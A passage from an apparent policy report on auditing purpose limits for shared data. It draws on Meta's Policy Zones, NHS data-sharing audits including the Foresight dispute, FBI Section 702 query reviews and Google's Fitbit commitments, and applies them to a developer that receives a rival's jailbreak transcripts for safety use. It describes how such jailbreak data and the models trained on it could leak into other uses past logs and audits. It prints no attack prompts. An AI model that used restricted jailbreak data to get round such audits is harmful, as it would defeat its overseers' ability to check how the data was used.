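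This can be true even though Facebook had accepted a ban in the settlement that relied on its ability to identify security numbers. Labelling a phone number when it arrives is much easier than tracking everything that programs later derive from it. One program may copy the number into a table of contact details, a second may use that table to link accounts that belong to the same person, and a third may use the links to predict what the person will buy. The prediction no longer contains the number, but might be less accurate without it. Information Age attributes Facebook's difficulty to its data having become intertwined over the years.

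Facebook replied, in a statement reported by Computing, that the document was not evidence of breaking the law because it described new controls the company was building rather than its existing ones. That is a reasonable point, since the engineers were arguing for a new system and had reason to dwell on the failings of the old one. But they were writing for colleagues, so their account is probably more candid than a statement to a regulator would have been. They wanted to send data from "tens of thousands" of entry points through a single checkpoint that would label the data with its permitted purposes.

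A court had already asked for something similar on a small scale. In a lawsuit over users' data that began in 2018, it ordered Facebook in November 2021 to list the data sources that might hold information about the named plaintiffs, according to the *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022). Facebook then produced a list of systems. A court can therefore force a company to map its data, but in this case it took more than three years of litigation.

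### Policy Zones

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since built a system called Policy Zones to enforce purpose limitation. Its engineers had first relied on controls at individual points, where a program checks whether a use is allowed before reading the data, combined with data-lineage records of the kind described earlier. Meta (2024) explains that this worked on a small scale but required engineers to audit too many separate data stores. The company then turned to information flow control, in which the restriction follows the data from one program to the next.

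With a security phone number, a system of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. An engineer labels the stored numbers "account security only".
2. A program that reads a labelled number becomes subject to the same restriction while it handles the number.
3. If the program tries to write the number, or something derived from it, to an advertising table, the system blocks it.
4. If the program writes to a permitted table, the label goes with the data, so the next program faces the same restriction.

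Meta stores much of its data in a warehouse, where programs use queries to process it in large batches. Policy Zones analyzes each query to find which inputs affect which outputs, and enforces the labels while the query runs. Meta (2025) reports that the system covers millions of data flows a day and checks users' consent trillions of times an hour.

*Policy Zones*, a talk by the Meta engineer Waye (2025), summarises the difficulties that labels cause. One is label creep. If the system labels a whole table because one column holds security phone numbers, every report based on the table inherits the restriction, even reports that never used that column. Soon a large share of the company's data is off limits for ordinary work. Labelling single columns or rows reduces the problem but requires much more bookkeeping.

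Engineers therefore need a way to remove labels, which Waye calls reclassification. For example, a count of how many people use two-factor authentication reveals nobody's phone number, so keeping it from the advertising team would be pointless. But somebody has to decide which results are harmless, and a careless or dishonest decision lets restricted data out through an approved route. Another Meta engineer, Marsala (2025), gave a talk on early versions of the system and why some approaches had failed.

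These accounts all come from Meta and its employees. The traffic figures show the company has put a great deal of work into the system, but a system can check trillions of uses and still miss a prohibited one, for example because nobody labelled the data. Outsiders could test it much as Venkatadri and colleagues tested Facebook, by supplying fresh phone numbers for security and checking whether advertisers can use them to target ads. The assessor could go further by planting labelled test records in the company's systems and searching the advertising systems for them. The 2019 settlement requires the assessor to report what testing supports each finding, so such an experiment would fit naturally into the assessment.

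An AI developer could use similar labels to enforce a purpose restriction on 1,000 jailbreak transcripts. If its model wrote 50,000 new attacks based on them, the new file would inherit the label, and the system would refuse to load either file into a coding run. This would prevent the most likely accidents and give auditors a record of each attempt to load the files.

The labels become much harder to apply once the company trains a model. If the company trains its main model to resist the attacks, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows, a strict system would label the model and everything it writes. Nobody could use the model for ordinary work until the company removed the label, and after that the system would no longer restrict what the model had learned from the transcripts. A separate filter could keep its label permanently, because it would be used only for filtering.

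## NHS patient data: contracts with a right to audit

England's National Health Service (NHS) shares patient records with universities, companies and charities for a stated purpose, and its auditors may check how the recipient handles them. Facebook's users had no such right to inspect what the company did with their phone numbers. A developer that sends jailbreaks to a rival could copy much of the NHS's arrangement.

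An organisation signs two documents before it receives any data. A framework contract sets the general rules, including how to destroy the data at the end. A separate data sharing agreement for each approved request names the data, purpose, legal basis and security measures, as NHS England explains. The NHS usually removes names and addresses, but a recipient could still recognise some patients by combining the records with other information, so the restrictions on use protect patients as well as the NHS.

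### The Partridge review

Until 2013, a public body called the NHS Information Centre handled this sharing. In early 2014, news that it had released records to an actuarial body raised public concern that insurers could get medical histories. Its successor, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), asked one of its own directors, Nick Partridge, to review eight years of releases. HSCIC was later renamed NHS Digital and merged with NHS England in 2023.

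PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which also assessed Facebook's privacy programme, carried out the inquiries. *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) reports that PwC found 3,059 releases of data that might identify patients. Universities received 879 of them and private companies 588. PwC then examined a sample of roughly 10%, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

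For two releases, the Centre's records didn't show who had received the data. Staff believed both lapses might have been harmless, but Partridge wrote that nobody had meant the system to "rely on a maybe". He and HSCIC's chair, Kingsley Manning, later told Parliament's Health Committee that they had resolved both cases. One was a record a contractor created by mistake, with no data behind it. In the other, a discrepancy in a woman's name had made her hard to trace.

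The records of who had approved each release were worse. Until April 2009 the contractor, Northgate, released hospital records on the Centre's behalf. Every release in the sample had some form of agreement, but PwC found no evidence that Northgate had obtained the Centre's permission before releasing the data. For releases made after the Centre took over the work, PwC couldn't confirm full compliance in about 10% of the sample. It also found nine medical studies that were receiving death records without the required approval from the Office for National Statistics. HSCIC suspended the studies but let the researchers keep the data they already had, because deleting it might have damaged years of useful work.

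Partridge found no misconduct by staff and no complaint from a patient, but he concluded that it was "not clear if data has been released for appropriate purposes in all cases". The sample tested how the Centre had approved and recorded its releases. It provided little evidence of how recipients used the data, since a recipient with a signed, approved and filed agreement could still have used the records for something else.

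To address this gap, he recommended that HSCIC check that recipients had deleted data from expired agreements, write one standard agreement with clear sanctions, and audit how recipients used, stored and deleted the data. He also asked for a technical way for researchers to use data without receiving it. HSCIC's *Review of data releases made by the NHS Information Centre* (2014) promised that a stronger audit function would halt the flow of data if it exposed any concerns. The audits began that August, according to HSCIC's *Data Sharing Agreements Audit* (2015).

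### The audit of Beamtree UK

Beamtree UK receives hospital records to build an analytics platform for NHS hospitals. The platform compares each hospital's performance with that of its peers and forecasts trends. NHS England audited the company between 18 and 27 May 2026 and classed the audit as routine (NHS England, 2026).

The auditors compared Beamtree's practices with the framework contract, the data sharing agreement and the company's own policies. They looked at how the data arrived, who could access it, what Beamtree did with it, how the company managed risks and daily operations, and how it would destroy the data. They interviewed staff by video rather than visiting the company, and reviewed documents including a log of project risks and the procedures for handling security incidents and deleting data.

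The auditors raised eight points:

| What the auditors found | Subject |
|---|---|
| Hospitals could download their own patient-level records, which the agreement did not mention | Use |
| The company's data protection registration number in the agreement was invalid | Paperwork |
| The register of information assets did not list the NHS datasets in detail | Record-keeping |
| Settings for automatically locking computers needed to match company policy | Security |
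| The incident procedure did not mention notifying NHS England immediately | Security |
| The deletion procedure needed clearer steps for destroying NHS data | Deletion |
| The agreement did not reflect the company's latest security assessment | Paperwork |
| Cloud storage settings did not match the company's policy on how long to keep data | Storage |

NHS England rated the overall risk as low. Beamtree corrected its registration straight after the interviews and agreed to set up a register just for NHS data. It must also write an action plan, which NHS England will check and follow up. These follow-ups can be done by reviewing documents. When NHS England reviewed an earlier audit of North Central London Integrated Care Board, which plans local health services, it closed every finding based on the action plan and evidence the board had supplied.

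Only the finding about downloads concerned what people could do with the data. Beamtree had discussed the download function with the NHS when it applied, but the agreement left it out. NHS England told the company to have the function considered for future versions of the agreement. The auditors could spot the mismatch because the function was a visible part of the product and they could compare it with a written list of permitted activities.

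The missing register entries would matter more in a dispute over misuse. An auditor tracing 1,000 jailbreaks through a rival's systems has to start from a record of which files the rival holds and where it stored them.

### What the auditors could have missed

The report's only statement about whether Beamtree had used the data for a forbidden purpose is that the company "confirmed" it had kept to the agreement and had not linked the records with another dataset. The report describes no test of this, though the auditors may have done one, because the report lists exceptions and not every check. It also states that the auditors saw only a sample of the company's activities. NHS Digital used almost the same wording about permitted use after auditing University College London (UCL) in 2022.

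Nothing in the report suggests that Beamtree misused the data. But suppose another recipient had secretly used its hospital records to train a model for pricing insurance. Its passwords, storage locations and deletion schedule could all be in order. The staff who joined the video call might not know about the model, and those who did would have good reason not to mention it. To find it, an auditor would need to see which programs had read the records, what those programs produced and where the results went. The recipient might also have copied the records to a computer the auditor didn't know about.

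Security and storage are easier to check than hidden uses because the auditor can compare a setting, a date or a location with the contract. As an invented example, suppose the NHS audited 10% of recipients a year and each audit had a 90% chance of finding a particular security fault. The chance of finding that fault at a given recipient would be 9% a year. If an audit had only a 20% chance of exposing a hidden use, the figure would be 2% a year, or about 10% over five years. Auditing every recipient every year would raise the annual chance only to 20%, so a sender should improve the audit method before paying for more visits.

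### The record of breaches and penalties

The NHS publishes its audit reports, which gives outsiders far more to examine than the Frontier Model Forum does. But NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits* doesn't give the share of recipients audited or the number of breaches of each type. NHS England's *Data sharing audits 2026* (2026) lists four audits and one follow-up for July, and its *Data sharing audits 2025* (2025) lists reports in seven months of that year. If July's batch was typical, seven such months would make about 30 audits a year. NHS Digital (2022) also sought outside help with the work, advertising a one-year contract for auditing services worth up to £450,000.

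Recipients must also report data breaches themselves. In the written parliamentary answer *NHS: Data Protection*, the health minister Merron (2026) counted ten such reports since March 2023: none in the rest of that year, three in 2024, five in 2025 and two in early 2026. She didn't separate security failures from forbidden uses. The low count could mean that recipients are careful, or that they don't notice breaches or don't report them. Beamtree's incident procedure, for example, left out the duty to notify NHS England, which is set by the clause Merron was asked about.

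The campaign group medConfidential says that no recipient has suffered a lasting sanction after an audit, even though some audits revealed serious breaches. It cites Harvey Walsh as one example, a company that NHS Digital found in breach of contract in September 2016. The group interprets a further audit, published in April 2017, as revealing at least four apparent breaches of data protection law.

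NHS England replies that a recipient can break its agreement without breaking the law or endangering anyone's privacy. For example, a recipient might store data somewhere other than the agreed location but equally secure, and NHS England can amend the agreement. For a serious breach, NHS England can suspend the recipient's access, require it to destroy the data, or report the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. But it weighs any penalty against possible harm to patient care, and prefers to help the recipient fix the problem.

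This defence is persuasive for most of the findings at Beamtree. Cutting off an analytics service over an invalid registration number would not help hospitals. The defence is weaker when a recipient repeats a serious breach, because a recipient that the NHS considers too useful to cut off has less reason to fear an audit. AI developers could face the same problem, since a company that stopped sharing jailbreaks with a careless rival might lose the rival's warnings.

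### From sending copies to giving access

Partridge proposed letting researchers use data without sending it to them, and this has since become a large part of how the NHS shares records. NHS England runs a controlled environment of the kind described earlier, called a secure data environment.

This removes several problems for auditors that arise when recipients hold copies. A university that never receives a file can't keep it too long in cloud storage or forget to destroy it. The NHS can also end a project by closing an account, instead of relying on the recipient's evidence that it deleted its copy. Partridge had to recommend a programme of work to find out whether recipients of earlier releases had deleted their copies.

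The protection depends on how the environment is built. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* gives the example of UK Biobank, a large research database of volunteers' health information. Biobank's supposedly safe analysis platform had a function for downloading all the data, and copies later appeared online.

Even if an environment keeps the data inside, a project there can go beyond the agreed purpose. Doctors' organisations feared this had happened with an AI model called Foresight.

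### Foresight

During the pandemic, the NHS collected patient records from general practitioners (GPs) for Covid-19 purposes only. Researchers at UCL and King's College London later used GP data, along with hospital and other records, to train Foresight inside the secure data environment. The model predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events.

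In June 2025 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that they hadn't known anyone was using the Covid data to train an AI model. In a statement from RCGP (2025), the College's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said doctors wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer conducted a review, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

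However, Foresight had gone through an approval process. In an earlier written answer, *NHS: Databases*, Merron (2025) explained that Foresight ran under an agreement for a research programme on Covid and heart disease, led by the charity Health Data Research UK. Independent advisers had reviewed that agreement eight times between 2020 and 2022. Each project then needed approval from the programme's board and from the NHS representative on it, and the programme had to keep a list of its projects and report to the NHS every quarter.

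medConfidential's complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), argued that the advisers had reviewed the general agreement but never Foresight itself. medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in the minutes of the NHS's data advisory group or of the panel that represents GPs. According to the complaint, NHS England also ended the programme's separate approval route. When the advisory group examined projects the board had already approved, it declined to support most of them. medConfidential is a determined critic of both organisations, but it drew this result from the NHS's published minutes.

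In 2022, three years before the dispute, NHS auditors examined a different UCL study under the same agreement and found that the named researcher wasn't a regular UCL employee. They expressly excluded the process for assessing and managing individual studies, through which Foresight was later approved. Even a thorough audit of Foresight might have found that the researchers were following their approved plan, but the doctors were concerned about whether that plan fitted the purpose for which they had supplied the data.

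"Covid-related research" is open to interpretation in much the same way as "safety". NHS England describes Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes following the pandemic, which plausibly counts as Covid-related. But a model trained on whole medical histories can also learn to predict heart attacks in people who never had Covid, and the team hoped to use it beyond Covid research.

The environment did help once the dispute began, because the trained model was on the NHS's computers and pausing the project also stopped work with the model. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that, before the pause, the researchers hadn't asked for any results to be checked for release. medConfidential wants the model to stay in the environment permanently, because it may contain patient data that no reviewer could find by inspecting it. Researchers could test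 it there and publish what they learned. This would suit a medical study better than an AI company, which needs to take its model out to sell it.

According to medConfidential, outsiders can't tell whether Foresight used only the datasets its researchers listed, because projects in the programme could reach all of the datasets available to it. NHS England could investigate, because the work took place in its own environment. To check purpose as well, NHS England would need a record of each use and someone to compare it with what the project had permission to do.

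According to medConfidential, a new government direction in 2026 authorised reuse of the GP data beyond Covid. An auditor who checked a new project against the current rules could find it compliant, even though the GPs had supplied the records under a promise of narrower use.

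## Section 702 searches: logging and reviewing every use

NHS auditors looked mainly at a recipient's contracts, settings and procedures, and seldom at individual uses of the data. By contrast, US Justice Department lawyers review every search of intercepted communications that Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) staff make for information about an American. The staff must write down their reason before each search. A developer that received 1,000 jailbreaks could keep a similar record of each training run that used them.

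The communications come from a programme that Congress created in 2008 as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It let the government compel US phone and internet companies to hand over the messages and calls of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The programme covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The government is not allowed to target Americans this way, but it collects their messages when they communicate with a target.

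The FBI investigates ordinary crimes as well as threats from abroad, so it could use messages collected without a warrant to look for evidence against Americans. Critics call its searches for Americans' communications "backdoor searches", as the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) explains. The FBI receives only part of the material, covering about 3.7% of targets in 2024. Even so, between 1,500 and 2,500 of its staff searched it in the year from April 2024, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). (DOJ is the Department of Justice, and its inspector general is an internal watchdog.)

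### The search standard and the record

With a few exceptions, every search has to pass three tests:

1. **Purpose.** The person searching must be trying to find foreign intelligence, which broadly means information about threats to national security or about foreign affairs.
2. **Justification.** Specific facts must make it reasonably likely that the search will find some.
3. **Design.** The search must be narrow enough not to bring up other material unnecessarily.

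Suppose an agent investigating a suspected foreign spy finds an American's phone number in the suspect's call records. A search for that number, limited to the suspect's case file, would probably pass. A search of every file for the American's surname would probably fail the design test. If the agent only wanted to know whether the American had evaded taxes, the search would fail the purpose test. Since April 2024 the law has explicitly banned searches solely to find evidence of a crime, except to prevent serious harm or meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence.

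When the FBI runs a search about an American, it must record the search term, the date, who ran the search and a written statement of the facts that justify it. An FBI lawyer must approve the search first, unless it could help prevent death or serious injury. If the term identifies a politician or a journalist, the FBI's Deputy Director must also approve the search. The person running the search has to enter the approver's name and the date before the software will run it.

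### The audit chain

The FBI sends its search logs every week to the Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers represent the government before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The lawyers check each search labelled as about an American. If they still have questions after reading the log and the approval form, they ask the person who ran the search or the lawyer for that person's office. For other searches, they review samples, send questionnaires and interview staff.

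The division must report every violation it finds to the court, and the department passes the information to Congress. The court reviews the search rules once a year and can require the government to correct them. The inspector general examines how well the whole system works. The FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing also checks the same searches about Americans, but its national security unit had only three employees and three contractors during the inspector general's review.

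Some of these layers depend on others. The division's lawyers can't log into the FBI's search systems, so they rely on the FBI's logs and answers. The inspector general relied on the division's judgement of which searches were improper and did not reassess individual searches.

The FBI also keeps no record of sensitive requests that the Deputy Director turns down. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended keeping one, because reviewers can't tell whether a standard is applied consistently if they see only the approvals. The FBI refused, saying this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy.

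### How reviewers judge a search

The division reviewed 9,089 searches about Americans made in the year after the 2024 law took effect. It found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the search standard, and most of the other 59 lacked the required approval.

Of the 68 failures, 37 were typing errors. A misspelled name fails the justification test because the agent has no facts about the person whose name was typed. Another 13 searches were too broad, usually because the agent forgot to apply a limit the lawyer had approved. In the remaining 18, the agent had too few facts, and usually couldn't connect the search term to a suspect, or the suspect to a foreign power.

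The reviewers could reach nearly all of these conclusions by comparing the search with its paperwork, without deciding what the agent privately wanted. None of the 68 searches failed the purpose test. Among searches not labelled as being about Americans, the division found 43 that failed it, all by one person who was only looking for spam to mark as irrelevant. The court later approved an exception for searches of this kind.

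The absence of purpose failures could mean that the agents were honest, or that reviewers can seldom disprove a plausible reason. The court had doubted the FBI's account of its purposes before. In 2021 the government reported that in three months the FBI had made no searches about Americans solely for evidence of a crime, and the court said this "strains credulity".

Reviewers also need to agree on what the standard means. The privacy group EPIC (2022) describes an earlier inspector general's report of a disagreement between FBI lawyers and the National Security Division over its meaning. The court called the FBI's interpretation "unreasonably lenient". Better records could not settle a dispute about what the wording allowed, as with Microsoft's contract with the European Commission.

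Staff don't have to write down a reason for searches that aren't about Americans, and they may struggle to remember the reason when a reviewer asks weeks or months later. One FBI field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches since June 2023. Staff there told the inspector general that the work was manageable, and that agents liked having a record to protect them.

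### Improper searches and the yearly totals

The division noticed a rise in improper searches around 2016. Many came from batch jobs, in which an agent runs a long list of names or numbers using one justification for the whole list. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's search rules, as applied, violated both the law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

The FBI responded in 2019 by requiring a written reason for every search about an American, but staff could choose one from a menu. Improper searches continued, and in 2020 and 2021 the division reported searches for people arrested during protests, members of Congress and, in batches, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

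The table gives the yearly totals published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, and the failure rates that the inspector general reports. The latest total comes from ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

| Year to November | FBI searches about Americans | Share of reviewed searches that failed the standard |
|---|---|---|
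| 2020 | 852,894 | Not given |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Not given |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Below 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Not given |

ODNI also reports a compliance rate of 98.9% for searches about Americans. The division found a corresponding rate of 98.6% for the year beginning April 2024 (127 violations in 9,089 searches). Both rates measure compliance with all the rules, including those on approvals. The 9,089 searches include repeats of the same term, which ODNI's totals leave out.

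The FBI made several changes shortly before the largest fall. Until mid-2021 its systems included Section 702 material in any search unless the user opted out, so staff often searched it without realising. The FBI reversed this default in June and August 2021. In June it also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch jobs of 100 searches or more, and that autumn it began requiring staff to write their own reasons instead of choosing from a menu.

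Searches about Americans fell steeply within months. In April 2022 the court called the new default the "only apparent explanation". The FBI introduced the Deputy Director's approval for sensitive searches in March 2022, too late to have started the fall. The approval may have prevented some later abuses, because the division found no sensitive search that failed the standard in the year from April 2024.

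The later falls followed further changes. In June 2023 the FBI introduced penalties for repeated negligence. That September it began requiring staff to write their reason before running a search instead of before seeing the results, because some had found ways to read the results without giving a reason. The 2024 law then required prior approval for every search about an American, and the total fell by another 90%.

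### Reasons for a lower total

The 2021 total was unusually high. Most of the increase over 2020 came from batch jobs in one investigation into foreign hackers who were trying to break into US infrastructure. Part of the fall in 2022 therefore reflects the end of that activity, although the 2022 total was still 86% lower than the 2020 total.

The new default also removed many accidental searches. This was an improvement, since those searches were improper, but it doesn't show that staff became more careful about the searches they chose to run.

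Staff may also have stopped making proper searches. FBI employees told the inspector general that some colleagues found the paperwork and audits too much trouble, or feared what they called "FISA jail", the loss of access after a mistake. None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves. The fear seems out of proportion to the penalties, since the FBI had judged more than 800 cases by November 2024 and found negligence in six. But if the fear is real, a low number of searches could mean that the FBI is missing threats.

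A total also leaves out searches that staff mislabel. The division found more than 60,000 labelling errors in 2021, and in over 90% of them staff had not marked a search as being about an American. In the later samples, 0.6% of the searches labelled as not about Americans were mislabelled in this way. One employee did this on purpose to avoid writing a justification.

The falling failure rate is better evidence of improvement than the falling total. But the rate for the earlier years comes from reviews of only a fraction of all searches, and the court warned in 2023 that serious violations could have gone undetected. Searches labelled as not about Americans are still only sampled, so serious violations among them could still be missed. If one search in 1,000 were seriously improper, a random sample of 498, the size of one of the division's reviews, would contain none about 61% of the time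 (0.999⁴⁹⁸ ≈ 0.61).

### The filter that left no record

In August 2024 the division learned of a function in the FBI's main system that let staff search without creating a record. Staff viewing a foreign target's communications could pick one of the target's contacts from a list and see only that person's messages. The system treated this as sorting the results of an existing search, so it didn't require a reason or approval, or log the selection.

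The division concluded that each selection was a new search, and that some had probably been about Americans. It argued that most would have met the standard, since they only narrowed a search that had already met it. But nobody could check, because the FBI had no record of the selections. The FBI switched the function off in early 2025, rebuilt it to log each selection and prompt users with the usual questions, and later switched it back on with the division's agreement.

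The lawyers who found the problem had been reading search logs for years. They sometimes noticed such functions while watching FBI staff use the system during office visits and training, which suggests that an auditor should observe the work as well as read the log.

The court returned to the subject in a secret opinion dated 17 March 2026. According to The American Prospect (2026), which cites the New York Times, the judge objected to filter tools used by the FBI and the National Security Agency and ordered the agencies to re-engineer them. The government had not published the opinion by late June, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the judge's objections covered the FBI's rebuilt filter. Wyden (2026), a US senator, told colleagues that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and put the details in a classified letter.

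### The law after June 2026

Congress twice extended Section 702 by a few weeks in April 2026 to allow more time to renew it, The Washington Times (2026) reported. On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law expired the next day.

The surveillance did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and that the court can still oversee them. The court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, so the programme could continue until March 2027. After that, unless Congress renews the law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. The bills before Congress in June included one to renew the law unchanged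 and another to require a warrant to search for Americans' communications.

The Justice Department's duty to review every search about an American was set to end even earlier, on 20 April 2026. The inspector general had recommended that the division continue the reviews anyway, and the FBI had said it would keep working with it on them.

### Searches and training runs

A training run is also a single event that a company can log. An engineer starts it at a known time, usually with a settings file that lists the datasets. A company that had received 1,000 jailbreaks could exclude them from all runs by default. An engineer who wanted to use them would have to write down why and get approval before starting the run, and an outside auditor would receive the log every week. The FBI's experience suggests that excluding the data by default would prevent the most mistakes, and that letting engineers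 pick "safety" from a menu of reasons would achieve little.

The closest parallel to a training run is a batch job, because in both, one reason has to cover a long list of items. Reviewers can check whether the facts justify each name in a batch job. An auditor could similarly ask why the company needed each file in a training run.

The auditor can't take the trained model apart in this way. In a simple form of training, the computer works out for each example how the model's weights should change, then applies the average:

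change in weights = −η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

*B* is the number of examples in one step, each *g* is the gradient for one example (the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error on that example), and η is the learning rate. Suppose a run mixes the 1,000 jailbreaks, each paired with a refusal, with 5,000 ordinary conversations and 20,000 programming problems. A step with 52 examples would contain two jailbreaks on average, and all 52 examples would adjust the same weights. The next step would start from the adjusted weights, so the jailbreaks would also influence what the model learned from later programming problems. The log could give a separate reason for using each dataset, but the finished model would not have a separate part for each reason.

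An engineer could also have two reasons for the run and write down only one. The ban on searching for evidence of a crime applies only if that is the sole purpose, so an agent with good grounds to expect foreign intelligence may search partly to find evidence of a crime. A "for safety use only" rule is stricter and would forbid training on the jailbreaks partly to improve a coding product. The company could make compliance easier to check by using the jailbreaks only in a separate run, with no data beyond what the safety work needs. But the SecureVibe experiment suggests that even such a run can improve a model's programming.

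The design test is also harder to apply to training. A reviewer can often tell from a search term and its limits that a search was too broad. But to find out whether a company used more data than it needed to teach a model to refuse, an auditor might have to repeat the training with less data and compare the models.

A search ends once the results appear, although other rules still limit what the FBI may do with them. But after training a model on the jailbreak file, the company can keep using the model and building on it without opening the file again. A log of direct uses would miss that later work, much as the FBI's log missed the filter, unless the agreement defined each later step as a use.

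Copying the FBI's approvals would also cause delays. Some requests for sensitive searches waited weeks or months for a decision. If attackers are already using a jailbreak, the recipient needs to train against it within days. Engineers who expect a long review may not use the file at all, which would leave the model unprotected. The recipient could approve a standard type of run in advance, such as training a separate filter, and review each run afterwards. It could reserve the slower approval for runs that change its main model.

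## Google and Fitbit: an independent trustee checks that data stays separate

Reviewers of the FBI's searches have to judge whether each agent had a good enough reason. Google accepted a simpler rule in 2020, when it wanted to buy the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit. It promised that its advertising business would not use Fitbit users' health data at all. A developer that received 1,000 jailbreaks could similarly promise to keep them away from the teams and systems that build its main product.

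Google made the promise to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's merger rules. The Commission feared that health data would help Google personalise advertisements in ways its rivals couldn't match. It rejected two versions of the promise as too weak before accepting the terms in *Case M.9660* (2020).

### The data store and its logs

The promise covers measurements of users' bodies, fitness and nutrition, and the locations that health apps record during exercise. It also covers anything derived from an identifiable user's measurements, so Google can't avoid it by turning a heart rate into a "fitness score". It protects users in the European Economic Area, which the terms define to include the UK.

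Google must keep the data apart as follows:

1. It puts the data in a restricted store, separate from every dataset that its advertising systems can reach.
2. An employee who wants access goes through a documented review. Google records the person's name, role, reason and date of access, and confirms that the person does not work in a reporting line related to advertising.
3. A Google service, such as Assistant, needs its own approval. The file lists which data the service may read, why, where it will keep the data and when it will delete them.
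4. If a service copies data out of the store, the copy goes into a temporary log with similar restrictions. Google keeps a map of all these places.

Staff with access may use the data for research and for "product development or improvement", which is about as vague as the "ongoing improvement" in Microsoft's contract with the Commission. The vagueness does less harm here because one only has to decide whether a use was for advertising, not whether it counts as improvement, and the terms list Google's advertising products by name.

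Every six months, an auditor compares the access logs with the approvals. Everyone in the logs must also appear in the approvals, and every approval must give a reason unrelated to advertising. Google's first offer had no such list of checks, and the European Commission concluded that nobody could have audited it against precise criteria.

Google's first offer would also have lasted only five years. The final promise runs for ten, until December 2030, and the Commission can extend the advertising part by up to ten more. The Commission wanted the longer period because new ways of making money from the data might take years to appear.

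### The monitoring trustee

A monitoring trustee, an independent person or firm approved by a regulator, audits whether a company keeps its commitments. In January 2021 the Commission approved ING Bank's London branch for the job, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* (2021). ING has a department that does this work. The terms require expertise in cybersecurity, data governance, algorithms and privacy, which the trustee can get by appointing a technical expert.

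ING has the right to "full and complete access" to the records, staff, sites and technical information it reasonably needs, except legally privileged documents. It can also examine how Google's systems produce the access logs, which is useful because logs can be incomplete, as the FBI's unlogged filter shows. The European Commission added this power late in the negotiations to reduce the risk that Google could get round the promise through "hidden technical features".

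ING reports to the Commission after each six-month period and sends Google a non-confidential version at the same time. If ING has reasonable grounds to think Google has broken the promise, ING must report this promptly. It may also share its reports with Ireland's data protection regulator. The terms don't require anyone to publish the reports, so the public may never learn what the audits found.

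The Commission made the advertising promise a condition of approving the merger. If Google broke the promise, the approval would no longer apply, and Google could also be fined. By comparison, Anthropic could recover no more than a year's fees from a customer that misused Claude.

### The indirect route into advertising

Companies that commented on the draft terms twice raised a problem they called algorithm contamination. An advertising system could benefit from health data it never read, by learning from another system that was allowed to read them.

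Suppose a Fitbit user lets YouTube use her exercise data, and YouTube starts recommending running videos. She watches them, and Google's advertising system uses that viewing history to show her ads for running shoes. Her health data has influenced the ads, although the advertising system never opened the restricted data store and the access logs show no violation.

The European Commission decided not to prohibit this. Using YouTube as an example, Google had estimated that Fitbit data could indirectly affect only a small percentage of the outcome of ad targeting, and said that preventing the effect would be very burdensome and prone to error. The Commission accepted that the effect would be "extremely limited" and that a specific rule would be disproportionate. It also noted that Google must let each user refuse to share the data with services such as YouTube and Search.

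The reasoning is plausible, because an advertising system draws on many other signals. But the estimate came from Google, and the percentage is redacted in the published decision. The estimate also relied on average weights, and an effect that is small on average can still be large for a few kinds of advertisement, such as those for running shoes or heart medicine.

An AI developer could do the same by training a separate filter on a rival's jailbreaks, then using the filter's scores as a reward when training its main model. A sharing agreement would have to specify whether the main model may learn from the filter's output.

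### The Privacy Sandbox commitments

Google later made a similar promise in the UK about its Chrome browser. It planned to replace third-party cookies in Chrome with tools it called the Privacy Sandbox. These cookies are small pieces of data that let advertising companies recognise the same person on different websites. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared that rival advertising companies would lose their information about users while Google kept its own.

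In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google. Some of them would limit how its advertising business could use Chrome users' browsing histories and data from Google Analytics, which measures traffic on other companies' websites. ING again served as trustee. According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, a consultancy, S-RM, joined that September as technical expert, mainly to help monitor data flows and judge the effects on the advertising market.

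The CMA published regular reports on the case, so much more is public about it than about Fitbit. According to the first report (CMA, 2022), Google had begun keeping access logs for the relevant systems, tagged advertisers' and publishers' data for extra protection, and written guidelines on which contacts between the Chrome and advertising teams were allowed. The CMA (2022) reported that by October, over 90% of staff in the relevant working groups had taken a training course, and that Google had to add detail to its records of design decisions so that reviewers could challenge them.

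Testing had begun by the end of the year. ING checked logs and other records to see whether staff followed Google's procedures, according to the CMA (2023), and S-RM assessed the access controls for people and groups working on the project. These checks mostly concerned how Google made decisions about the new tools, and did not test whether anyone in advertising had read a user's browsing history.

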